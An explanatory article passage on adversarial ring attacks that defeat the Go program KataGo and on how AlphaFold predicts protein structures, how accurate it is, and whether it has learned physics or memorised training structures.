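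The third defence used a transformer, a type of network in which any point can exchange information directly with any other. This might avoid the problem if it comes from passing information between neighbouring points. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch by self-play until it reached about the level of top human players. The original ring attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. In total, training the attacker took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer, although most of that had gone into the original attacker. The result is evidence against convolutional networks being the only cause, and leaves self-play as a likely one.

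A network combining convolutional and transformer layers has done better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that this design cut the average chance of falling to the original ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. According to Tseng and colleagues, the test used a set of positions from the earlier attack. An attacker trained against the new network might well succeed more often.

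It is unclear whether KataGo's newest networks have the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that appeared from May 2024, and still stronger ones were announced on KataGo's training site in March and April 2026. There seem to be no published attacks on any of these. Their higher ratings are not evidence either way, since the version that first lost to the ring was already far stronger than any human.

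### Why the average hides the weakness

Suppose that a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents and 4.3% against the attacker, as the patched KataGo did at 4,096 visits. (The 99.9% is only an illustration.) If one opponent in 1,000 is the attacker, the program's overall win rate is

0.999 × 99.9% + 0.001 × 4.3% ≈ 99.8%.

| Share of opponents using the attack | Overall win rate |
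|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.3% |
| All | 4.3% |

Over 1,000 games, the program would lose about two games instead of one, and nobody would notice the difference. This fits the history of KataGo, which many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with since 2019. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before they did.

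Self-play training does little to correct a mistake that affects very few games, because the mistake hardly changes how often the program wins. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but that guarantee does not cover a real program, which has trained on only a tiny fraction of possible positions.

The overall win rate also changes with the mix of opponents. People who want to win will use a winning strategy once they hear of it, so the share of attackers can rise from zero to one in ten without any change in the program. KataGo is still superhuman under the earlier definition, provided the stated conditions include opponents who play normal Go.

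### Does KataGo lack a concept?

KataGo could not reliably recognize when a large group that formed a ring was about to be captured. Its results in normal Go were good reason to think that it could, because any person who played that well would certainly know when a large group was in such danger. A program can evidently be strong on average and still lack a concept that beginners learn in their first months.

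The contest was arguably unfair. KataGo could not learn from its losses, so it stayed just as vulnerable however many games it played, whereas a professional who had lost two ring-shaped groups would start to watch for them. Nor has any human faced an opponent that had practised a million times against a frozen copy of them. Perhaps every champion has a similar weakness that nobody has had the means to find.

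I think both points are correct about the win rate.

It measures how badly a fixed strategy can do against someone who has studied it, and no comparable figure exists for people. But the claim that the program lacks a concept rests on the positions in the games. Tseng and colleagues suggest imagining a person of ordinary skill taking over from the program at a critical moment, without knowing what happens next. If that person would reliably do much better, the program has failed in a way a human would not.

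By their account, KataGo fails this test because an amateur would handle the ring positions correctly virtually every time, for instance by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself falls. They base this claim on the positions, and the attacker's low rank after thousands of public games supports it. The amateurs in those games, like KataGo, had not trained against the attack. The reply shows that people do not share this weakness, though they may have other hidden ones.

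A better objection is that KataGo lacked examples, not the ability to learn the concept. It learned to deal with the rings it trained on, and defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. Yet attacks using rings with a different size or interior still worked, although human players find these rings about equally easy to handle. KataGo evidently learned something narrower than the concept a person would have taken from the same examples. This doesn't settle whether such errors rule out understanding altogether.

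It is also uncertain how far the result extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a reliable system, since the programs are far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. They expect open-ended tasks to be harder. That is reasonable, but self-play has its own drawback, because the program only meets opponents that play as it does. Training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft, might leave fewer gaps of this kind. A system that learns from human data sees different examples, so its gaps may be in different places.

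## How does AlphaFold predict protein structures, and how accurately?

AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, much as the original AlphaGo learned from games played by people. AlphaGo Zero could replace those games with self-play because a computer can use the rules of Go to determine who won, but there is no comparable rule for checking whether a predicted protein shape is right.

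A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein's sequence is a string of letters, often several hundred long. The shape the chain folds into largely determines what the protein does in the body. Sequences are now cheap to read, but finding a single shape can take months or years of laboratory work. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the paper that describes AlphaFold 2, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) counted about 100,000 proteins with known structures and billions with known sequences.

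AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein from its sequence, but not how the chain folds into that shape. It learned from finished structures and does not have to model the process that produces them. People often say that AlphaFold solved the protein folding problem, but that term covers both the final shape and the folding process.

In principle, a computer could find a protein's shape by simulating the forces between all its atoms, but this takes too much computation even for moderately sized proteins. According to *Starting at Go*, by around 2010 researchers had begun to turn from pure physics to statistics based on evolution.

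### Clues from related sequences

Different species carry different versions of the same protein, inherited from a common ancestor. A multiple sequence alignment lists these versions in rows, with corresponding positions in the same column. Here is an invented one with four short sequences:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein A | M | K | V | L | G | S | E | A |
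| Protein B | M | K | I | L | G | S | E | A |
| Protein C | M | E | V | L | G | T | K | A |
| Protein D | M | E | I | L | G | S | K | A |

K stands for lysine, which is positively charged, and E for glutamate, which is negatively charged. In every sequence, one of positions 2 and 7 has a K and the other has an E. If the two positions touch in the folded protein, their opposite charges attract and help to hold it together. A mutation that made both charges negative would push them apart, and the protein would probably work less well until a second mutation restored the match. Position 3 varies too, but V and I each appear there once with K and once with E at position 2, so nothing suggests that positions 2 and 3 touch.

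Four sequences are far too few to rely on. Two Ks and two Es can fill column 7 in six orders, and two of those match column 2 perfectly, so a match this good would happen by chance one time in three. Proteins C and D may also have inherited both changes from a single ancestor, in which case the alignment shows one event twice. Such coincidences are much rarer with hundreds of distantly related sequences. Lee and Porter (2026) say in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that about 98% of pairs that evolve together are also close in space. The share of all contacts that can be found this way could be lower, since many may leave no trace in the sequences.

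AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while more than about 100 sequences improve it only slightly. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but can refine the details without it.

### How AlphaFold 2 turns a sequence into a shape

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for sequences of proteins related to its target. One of these databases, which DeepMind's team helped assemble, holds over 2 billion sequences. The program can also use structures that laboratories have already determined for related proteins.

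The network then works with two tables. One holds the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target, so the table for a protein of 200 amino acids has 40,000 entries. Each of these entries is a list of numbers that represents how the two amino acids relate.

A part of the network called the Evoformer updates both tables through 48 blocks of layers. In each block, it uses patterns in the alignment to update the pair table. In the toy alignment, positions 2 and 7 change together, which could affect the entry for that pair. The pair table also affects how the network processes the alignment.

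The pairs must also be consistent with one another. Structural biologists measure distances in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If one amino acid is 5 Å from a second, and the second is 6 Å from a third, the first and third cannot be more than 11 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. DeepMind's researchers built this triangular arrangement into the network, which learned from examples how to use it.

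Next, the structure module produces the coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. It often breaks the chain as it does this, which lets it adjust every part of the protein at once. At the end, a conventional physics program repairs the bonds, which makes the chemistry look right but does not improve the accuracy scores.

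The whole network then runs again with its own output as part of the input, a procedure called recycling. Jumper and colleagues extracted an intermediate structure after each of the 48 blocks in four passes, giving 192 structures per protein. For the protein LmrP, the network found the right shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the parts almost to the end. These structures don't simulate folding, because the network starts with all the amino acids at a single point, which no real protein does.

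DeepMind trained AlphaFold on laboratory-determined structures released by April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. To get more examples, the researchers had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences and kept the predictions it was confident about. They then trained a new network on a mixture of these and the laboratory structures, which raised accuracy considerably. This is a little like self-play because the system supplies some of its own training data, but it only works if the confident predictions are usually right.

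The confidence score is called pLDDT, for predicted local distance difference test, and runs from 0 to 100. The underlying test compares a predicted structure with an experimental one by checking whether each amino acid is at the right distance from its neighbours. AlphaFold estimates the result without an experimental structure. Users generally treat a score above 90 as very high confidence and a score below 70 as low. Across 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the score had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy.

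### What AlphaFold 3 changed

Proteins do much of their work by attaching to other molecules, but AlphaFold 2 did not model most of these molecules. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and ligands (small molecules, including many drugs, that bind to proteins). Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that a single system handles nearly every type of molecule in the Protein Data Bank.

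The rigid pieces in AlphaFold 2 were designed for amino acids, so they were hard to use for other molecules. AlphaFold 3 works on individual atoms and uses diffusion, a technique common in image generators. During training, the network learns to recover the atoms' positions in a known structure after random noise has been added to them. It learns local chemistry, such as the distance between bonded atoms, from small amounts of noise, and the overall shape from large amounts. To make a prediction, AlphaFold 3 starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. It also replaces the Evoformer with a simpler component called the pairformer and relies less on the alignment.

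Abramson and colleagues tested a version of AlphaFold 3 on 428 proteins with ligands attached. It did much better than traditional docking programs, which try to fit a ligand into a protein, even though those programs had the protein's experimental structure and AlphaFold 3 had only its sequence.

Diffusion also brought a new kind of error. The network produces sharply defined local structure even where the positions are uncertain, so it sometimes gave a definite shape to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. DeepMind greatly reduced this by also training the network on an earlier AlphaFold's predictions, which show such stretches as long, loose loops. In 4.4% of cases in the ligand test, AlphaFold 3 produced a molecule with the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. It also tends to give one static structure for a molecule that moves. For example, the protein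 cereblon is open on its own and closed when a certain drug binds to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases.

AlphaFold 3 is more general than AlphaZero in one respect, because it uses the same network for many kinds of molecule, while AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3 beat the specialised methods in all but one category. However, its task is always to predict the positions of atoms.

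### The blind contest

AlphaFold 2's main test is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which has run every two years since 1994. Independent assessors compare the predictions with laboratory structures that have not yet been published, so no program can have trained on those structures.

The assessors' usual score is GDT, the global distance test, which runs from 0 to 100. They lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and count how many amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of where they should be. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is

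(60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75.

The score uses one atom per amino acid, from the chain's backbone. It doesn't measure the side chains, which stick out from the backbone and differ from one amino acid to another.

AlphaFold 2 entered the CASP14 structure-prediction competition in 2020 and won by a wide margin. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. These figures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. Jumper and colleagues excluded it because experimental structures also contain flaws, though they accept that this sometimes hides real mistakes in a prediction.

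AlphaFold was also accurate outside the CASP contest, with a median error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close match in its training data. That error is higher than in CASP, but the CASP figures are for domains, the sections of a protein that fold as a unit. In a whole chain, AlphaFold can predict each domain correctly and still misplace the domains relative to each other.

### What was routine by 2024, and what was still hard

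By CASP16 in 2024, the latest contest with published assessments, predicting the shape of a single domain had become routine. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best prediction for every target had the right overall fold. Accuracy for single proteins had barely changed since 2022. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), who include the contest's organisers, suggest in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that this is because most predictions already match the experiments as closely as experimental error allows.

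Most of the remaining low scores were for large proteins. Of the 21 targets where the best GDT was below 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids. This is partly due to how GDT works, since a small error in the angle between two parts of a long protein moves the far end a long way.

Another failure involved a piece of a bird virus protein that the experimenters had cut short. In the laboratory structure, the end of the piece folded back and joined a flat sheet, but most predictions showed it as a long helix, similar to AlphaFold 3's prediction for the uncut protein. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the cut changed the shape and that current programs don't account for such cuts well enough.

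Complexes of several proteins were harder to predict. In 2020, only 31% of these targets had a successful prediction from any team. In 2022, after DeepMind had released a version of AlphaFold for complexes, 90% did. But using a stricter standard, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) find in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* that even the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of the 2024 targets to high accuracy.

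The structures of antibodies bound to their targets were particularly hard to predict. An antibody and a virus protein have no long shared evolutionary history, so an alignment contains little information about where they touch. The team that did best on these complexes relied mainly on a traditional docking method and succeeded on over 60% of them. There were only eight, so this result might not hold up in a larger test.

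Results for RNA, a relative of DNA that can also fold into complicated shapes, were much worse. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) describes the field as stuck in a "pre-AlphaFold era". Almost every prediction was poor when there was no similar structure to copy. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the most likely reason is that laboratories have determined far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so there is less to learn from. However, a later analysis, *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16*, found that the best prediction got the general layout right for a substantial share of single RNA molecules, though rarely for complexes of several RNA molecules.

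Drug designers also want to know how strongly a ligand binds. Abriata and Dal Peraro call the predictions of binding strength "totally unreliable". Using the ligand's molecular weight alone worked about as well as sophisticated methods, and sometimes better. The predictions did not improve even when the teams were given the experimental structures of the protein and ligand. Many specialists in this problem had not entered, so better methods may exist.

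### Is it as good as an experiment?

An experimental structure is partly an interpretation. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and use the scattered rays to calculate a map of where the electrons are. They build a model of the atoms that fits this map and deposit it in the Protein Data Bank. When AlphaFold's prediction differs from a deposited model, either could be wrong, and some scientists suggested that the prediction might be more accurate.

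Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested this by measuring how well deposited models and AlphaFold 2 predictions fitted 102 high-quality maps, calculated without using the deposited models. The deposited models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the predictions averaged 0.56. Part of the gap came from predictions that were slightly bent or stretched overall, but correcting for this only raised their average to 0.67. The researchers had used AlphaFold predictions as a starting point when calculating the maps, so any leftover bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

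Proteins are flexible, so even two good experiments do not agree exactly. To allow for this, the researchers also compared pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

| | Median difference | Share more than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
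| Prediction, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experiments on the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score is useful because the error grows steadily as the score falls. It is also a better warning of error than KataGo's estimated chance of winning was during the ring attacks. But in the group with the highest confidence scores, one in ten amino acids was still more than 2 Å from its position in the deposited model.

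AlphaFold was weaker at predicting side chains. Among amino acids with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the predicted side chains differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the map. For pairs of experiments, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold also got 7% clearly wrong among the 733 amino acids that mattered most to biologists, those mentioned by name in the original papers on these structures.

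I think these findings are mostly compatible with the CASP organisers' view that predictions for single proteins are about as close to experiments as they can get, because GDT cannot detect the smaller differences. Its tightest limit is 1 Å, so a backbone atom 0.6 Å out of place counts the same as one 0.3 Å out, and errors in side chains do not affect the score. The organisers also look at the best prediction from any team, while Terwilliger and colleagues used ordinary AlphaFold 2 predictions.

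"Experimental accuracy" therefore fairly describes the predicted backbones of many single proteins. It is misleading for someone who wants to know exactly how a drug fits into a pocket, where an error of 1 Å can matter. An experiment can also show a bound drug or metal ion, which AlphaFold 2 does not take into account. But experimenters make mistakes too, and at CASP16 the predictions helped an assessor suggest improvements to three experimental structures.

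### How scientists use the predictions

Not all of AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures are reliable. In the predictions for human proteins, only 36% of amino acids have a pLDDT above 90, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*. Many low-scoring human regions probably have no fixed shape, in which case a low score is correct. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, 86% of amino acids scored above 90, so the error rates they found for whole structures are probably lower than the rates for typical human proteins.

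Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses, and laboratories already use them to speed up experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the detector records the brightness of the scattered rays but not their phase, which researchers need to calculate the electron density map. If they have a similar structure, they can use it to estimate the phases. *AlphaFold two years on* lists cases in which an AlphaFold prediction worked for this after every structure from the Protein Data Bank had failed.

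### In what sense is this superhuman?

Nobody can work out a protein's shape by reading its sequence of several hundred amino acids, so there is no human expert to compare AlphaFold with, as Lee Sedol was for AlphaGo. AlphaFold is far faster than a laboratory but not more accurate. Once the database search is done, it takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids.

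A fairer comparison is with people who also have to predict the structure. CASP accepts entries from experts who use software and correct its output by hand, and for much of the contest's history they did better than fully automatic programs. AlphaFold 2 beat both kinds of entry in 2020. *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*, a virology paper, describes the margin as dramatic. In 2024, the best single entry for individual proteins was fully automatic. "Superhuman" is a reasonable description if it means better than experts with their own software at predicting the shapes of single proteins in a blind test. It does not fit DNA and RNA, where seven teams did better than AlphaFold 3 in 2024, six of them with human experts involved.

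## Has AlphaFold learned the physics of proteins?

AlphaFold may be accurate on natural proteins because it has learned general rules that link sequences to shapes, or because it matches each new sequence to structures in its training data. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) call these the generative and associative explanations. They describe the two as extremes, so AlphaFold could do some of each.

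CASP scores do little to show whether AlphaFold has learned general rules or matches proteins to examples it has seen, because many natural proteins resemble something in the training data and good matching would score well on them. Unusual proteins are a better test. If AlphaFold has learned general rules, it should predict shapes unlike any in its training data, and its predictions should change when researchers alter a sequence in a way that would disrupt the real protein's structure. If it relies on matching, it will tend to return the familiar shape in both cases.

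However, a network could learn general rules for turning the clues in an alignment into a shape without learning anything about the forces between atoms. Such a network would work on a new fold if it had a good alignment, but it might not detect when a change to one sequence stops the protein from folding.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on ligands that had lost their reason to stay in place. Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help to hold it in its pocket. The researchers changed the 11 amino acids nearest to it in three ways:

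- Removal replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain.
- Packing replaced them all with phenylalanine, whose bulky side chain fills the pocket.
- Inversion replaced each one with an amino acid very different from it in size and polarity.

With the normal sequence, AlphaFold 3 placed ATP within 0.2 Å of its real position. After removal, all four programs still put ATP in much the same place. After packing, two of them (RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1) left ATP entirely inside a pocket that should have been full. In several predictions, atoms overlapped in physically impossible ways.

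The researchers then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand complexes with the same kinds of change. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, the share that put the ligand within 2 Å of its real position fell from 78% to 42–52%, depending on the change. AlphaFold 3 therefore lost between a third and nearly half of its correct placements, but kept more than half despite the damage.

Leaving the ligand in place is a mistake only if the real ligand would leave. Masters and colleagues checked this for CDK2 by simulating physical forces. ATP was in the pocket 61% of the time in the normal protein, 42% after removal, and never after packing or inversion. The removal test is therefore weak evidence, since ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone. Packing and inversion are better tests, but the reported simulations cover only CDK2 and one other protein, and some of the 285 altered sites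 may still bind their ligands.

Changing the ligand gave mixed results. When the researchers blocked glucose's hydrogen bonds one at a time, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its usual pocket, as it should. When they replaced ATP's negatively charged end with a positively charged one, AlphaFold 3 hardly moved it until the charge reached +3, and even then only part of the molecule left the pocket.

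Masters and colleagues suspect that the alignment caused these results. A database search with the altered sequence probably finds the same relatives, so most of the network's input stays the same. This explains the results better than memorization of particular complexes does. Three of the four programs were just as unresponsive to the changes in MEK1, a complex none of them had trained on, and a protein's sensitivity to the changes did not depend on how many similar examples the training data contained.

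### Mutations meant to destroy the fold

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tried to disrupt the structures of 200 whole proteins, half single chains and half complexes, all released after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. They changed 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the amino acids. They chose substitutions to do as much damage as possible, for instance by replacing a small amino acid that avoids water with a large one that attracts it. They also favoured the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to be in the protein's core.

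The study compared shapes using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 usually means that two structures have the same fold. With 40% of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same fold for single chains, on average, as it did for the original proteins. Over 40% of the complexes also kept their predicted fold. The places where chains touch were more sensitive, and about half of them had changed substantially by the time 20% of the amino acids were changed. Deleting 10% of the amino acids also left most single chains with the same predicted fold.

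AlphaFold is sometimes right to predict the same fold after many of a protein's amino acids have been changed. Natural relatives that share only about 30% of their sequence often have the same fold, and a protein with 40% of its amino acids changed still shares 60% with the original. A program that predicted a new shape for every sequence this different would be wrong about many real proteins.

Feldman and colleagues reply that evolution has already removed most changes that would stop a protein's natural relatives from folding, whereas the researchers picked changes for their harmfulness. Their reply is convincing, because the number of changes matters less than what the changes do. A useful further test would be to make the same number of mild substitutions in the same proteins. If AlphaFold's predictions changed equally little, that would show that the program cannot tell harmful changes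 from harmless ones.

A more basic limit of the experiment is that nobody made the mutated proteins in a laboratory to see what shape they took. Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction only with AlphaFold's own earlier prediction. The results show that AlphaFold's output barely changes, but we have to infer that it should have changed. That inference is safe for most proteins with harmful substitutions at 40% of their amino acids, but less safe at 5%, because some proteins tolerate a few.

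The right output is also unclear. Many of the mutants probably have no stable shape, but AlphaFold has to produce coordinates for every sequence, and it trained almost entirely on proteins that do fold. At best, it can report low confidence. On a scale where users treat 0.6 as the threshold for high confidence, AlphaFold 3's average fell from 0.73 with 5% of the amino acids changed to 0.62 with 20%, and dropped below the threshold only at 40%. The score therefore doesn't help someone who wants to know about a handful of mutations.

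The alignment probably contributes here too. In an alignment of 1,000 sequences, changing 40% of one sequence alters only 0.04% of the letters, although AlphaFold also receives the altered sequence separately. In the main substitution test, the researchers kept the original protein's alignment. Building a new one for each mutant made the predictions change slightly less, presumably because the search still found the original protein's relatives. ESMFold, which uses a language model of protein sequences instead of an alignment, changed its predictions sharply between 20% and 40% substitution. This does not show that ESMFold has learned more physics, because it is less accurate than AlphaFold on normal proteins and nobody knows whether its new shapes for the mutants are right.

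### Similar sequences with different folds

In a few natural proteins, a small change in sequence produces a different fold, and laboratories have measured the resulting structures. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024), in *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*, describe two versions of a human protein called BCCIP. Their sequences are about 80% identical, but their structures differ by more than 12 Å. AlphaFold 2 and 3 accurately predict the structure of the common version, BCCIPβ, but they also predict that structure, with high confidence, for the other version, BCCIPα. BCCIPα's structure came out in 2023, after the cutoff for both programs' training data.

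Experimenters determined BCCIPα's structure while it was attached to another protein, so on its own it might look like BCCIPβ. But adding the other protein to AlphaFold's input did not change the prediction. This case demonstrates false matching better than the artificial mutants do, because there is a real structure to compare the prediction with.

Fold-switching proteins have a single sequence but take two different folds, rearranging themselves in response to a change such as a new binding partner or temperature. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins. They generated more than 280,000 structures with AlphaFold 3, several versions of AlphaFold 2, and two methods that alter the alignment to encourage more varied predictions. They counted a protein as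 a success if each of its two folds resembled at least one predicted structure.

By this generous standard, all the methods together succeeded for 32 of the 92 proteins (35%), and AlphaFold 3 alone succeeded for seven. Both folds of all 92 proteins were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data, and both folds of 78 were probably in AlphaFold 3's. If AlphaFold works by matching, it usually matches a sequence to only one of the structures in its training data.

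The researchers also tested seven proteins with a fold that AlphaFold was unlikely to have seen, including BCCIPα, and counted one success. That is a lower rate than 35%, but seven is a small sample. If the true success rate were 35%, AlphaFold would get one or none right in about 24% of such tests. Five of the seven proteins were also relatives of RfaH, so the results are not independent.

RfaH itself provides stronger evidence of memorisation. One end of this bacterial protein switches between a bundle of helices and a set of sheets. The alignment indicates sheets, and AlphaFold 2 predicts them on its first pass. As it feeds its output back through the network, its prediction for that end changes to helices, which match a structure in the Protein Data Bank.

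Chakravarty and colleagues then gave the network only the sequence of that end of RfaH, with no alignment and no recycling. All 25 predicted structures had helices, yet in the laboratory this piece forms sheets when it is on its own. Neither an alignment nor the physics of the isolated piece can explain the helices, so the most likely remaining explanation is that the network memorised the training structure.

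### Training without the second fold

A more direct test of memorisation is to keep a structure out of the training data. Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé had trained CFold, a network with AlphaFold 2's design, on a set of proteins that left out alternative shapes. Schafer and Porter ran CFold on eight fold-switching proteins. Its training data included one fold of each protein, but the second fold of only one. AlphaFold 2 can predict both folds for seven of the eight.

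With ordinary alignments, CFold predicted all nine of the folds in its training data and none of the seven outside it. The researchers then tried several ways of selecting sequences for the alignment and generated between 1,300 and 4,300 structures for each protein. This yielded a correct, high-confidence prediction for one of the seven, a fold of the bacterial clock protein KaiB. That prediction would not have met the stricter standard that Bryant and Noé had used.

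CFold also had fewer training examples than AlphaFold 2, so it may have learned the general rules less well. Schafer and Porter doubt this, because CFold had over 50,000 training structures and earlier research found that AlphaFold 2's design works nearly as well with 10,000 as with more than 100,000. But that finding concerns overall accuracy, and rare second folds may take more examples to learn.

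The same finding is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the matching explanation. If AlphaFold mainly looked up similar structures, removing nine-tenths of its training structures should have made it much less accurate. Perhaps 10,000 structures already include most common folds, or perhaps the network learns rules that it can reuse. Both could be true, and fold-switching proteins would still be hard to predict, because AlphaFold would have to find a second structure for a sequence that already has a good one.

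### Evidence for learned rules

A protein normally settles into a shape with low energy, roughly as a ball settles at the bottom of a valley. Researchers can use physics to calculate the energy of any one shape, but there are far too many shapes to try them all. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022), Roney and Ovchinnikov argue that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function but needs the alignment to find the right region to search.

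Their evidence is that AlphaFold can rank candidate structures. The method gives the network a candidate structure with the side chains removed and no alignment, then uses the network's confidence in the resulting prediction to score the candidate. According to Chakravarty and colleagues, the method picked out good structures from varied candidates for 283 proteins. A network that could only use alignments could not do this, though recognising structures from training might explain some of the success.

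Chakravarty and colleagues used the same method to predict which of a fold-switching protein's two folds is more stable. It was right 50% of the time. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, because it can be hard to tell which fold is more stable, especially when both bind other molecules. Still, an accurate energy function should have done better than chance.

These results are compatible if AlphaFold's energy function is accurate only close to real structures. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* examines LC8, a protein that attaches to flexible stretches of many others. AlphaFold predicted LC8's binding partners well, and its scores rose with the measured strength of binding. The paper concludes that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but that it probably resembles the natural one only near the bottoms of energy valleys. Such a function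 could distinguish a good structure from a slightly distorted one, but it could not reliably compare two distant valleys or detect that a mutation had made a valley disappear.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy on newer proteins with no close match in its training data is also evidence that it learned general rules. But a protein with an unfamiliar sequence can still have a familiar shape. Feldman and colleagues searched the structures available before AlphaFold 3's training cut-off for the closest shape to each of their single-chain proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence score was higher when the closest shape was more similar (a correlation of 0.39), but it was almost unrelated to how similar the two sequences were (0.03). They take this as a sign that the score partly measures familiarity. That may be right, but familiar shapes may also be easier to predict, in which case a good confidence score should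 be higher for them.

### Hundreds of new ligands

The largest test on unpublished structures comes from a drug discovery project. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) uses structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The team determined these structures after the programs' training cut-offs and had not published them, so none of the programs could have memorised them. For 489 of the ligands, the experimental structure was clear enough to judge a prediction.

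AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their real positions. Boltz-2, a later version of Boltz-1, placed 53%, and DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate for ligands unlike any Mac1 ligand in its training data as for more similar ones. If accuracy depended mainly on memorizing training structures, we might expect Boltz-2 to have done best, because its training data extended to a later date and could include more Mac1 structures.

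The protein was not new, though. Up to 326 of the project's earlier Mac1 ligands were in public databases before the cut-offs. All 551 new ones bind in the same pocket, and most belong to four chemical families. A program that had learned where ligands sit in this pocket would have had a large advantage. The test shows that AlphaFold 3 can place new ligands in a familiar pocket, but not that it can predict how a ligand binds to an unfamiliar protein.

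AlphaFold 3 was much worse at predicting how Mac1 itself moves. In 20 of the experimental structures, a loop had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It predicted four of the 19 backbone twists, along with eight that did not occur. Crystal packing may have caused some of these movements. Yet AlphaFold 3 often put the ligand in the right place even when it got the pocket's shape wrong, which is odd if it works out the ligand's position from the forces between the ligand and the protein.

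A tendency to place ligands where similar ligands usually go may therefore explain both the successes with Mac1 and the failures with CDK2. This tendency is very useful when the pocket is intact but leads to errors when someone has filled it. Similarly, KataGo's method of evaluating large groups worked in normal games but failed when an attacker built a ring.

### Which uses depend on the answer?

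Someone who wants the overall fold of a natural protein with many known relatives does not need to know which explanation is right. AlphaFold has passed blind tests on such proteins, and it would stay accurate on similar ones whether it uses general rules or good matching. The same is true of placing a new ligand in a well-studied pocket, if the pocket keeps its usual shape. Checking for overlapping atoms is still worthwhile, and Masters and colleagues recommend physical simulations or experiments before relying on a prediction for something important.

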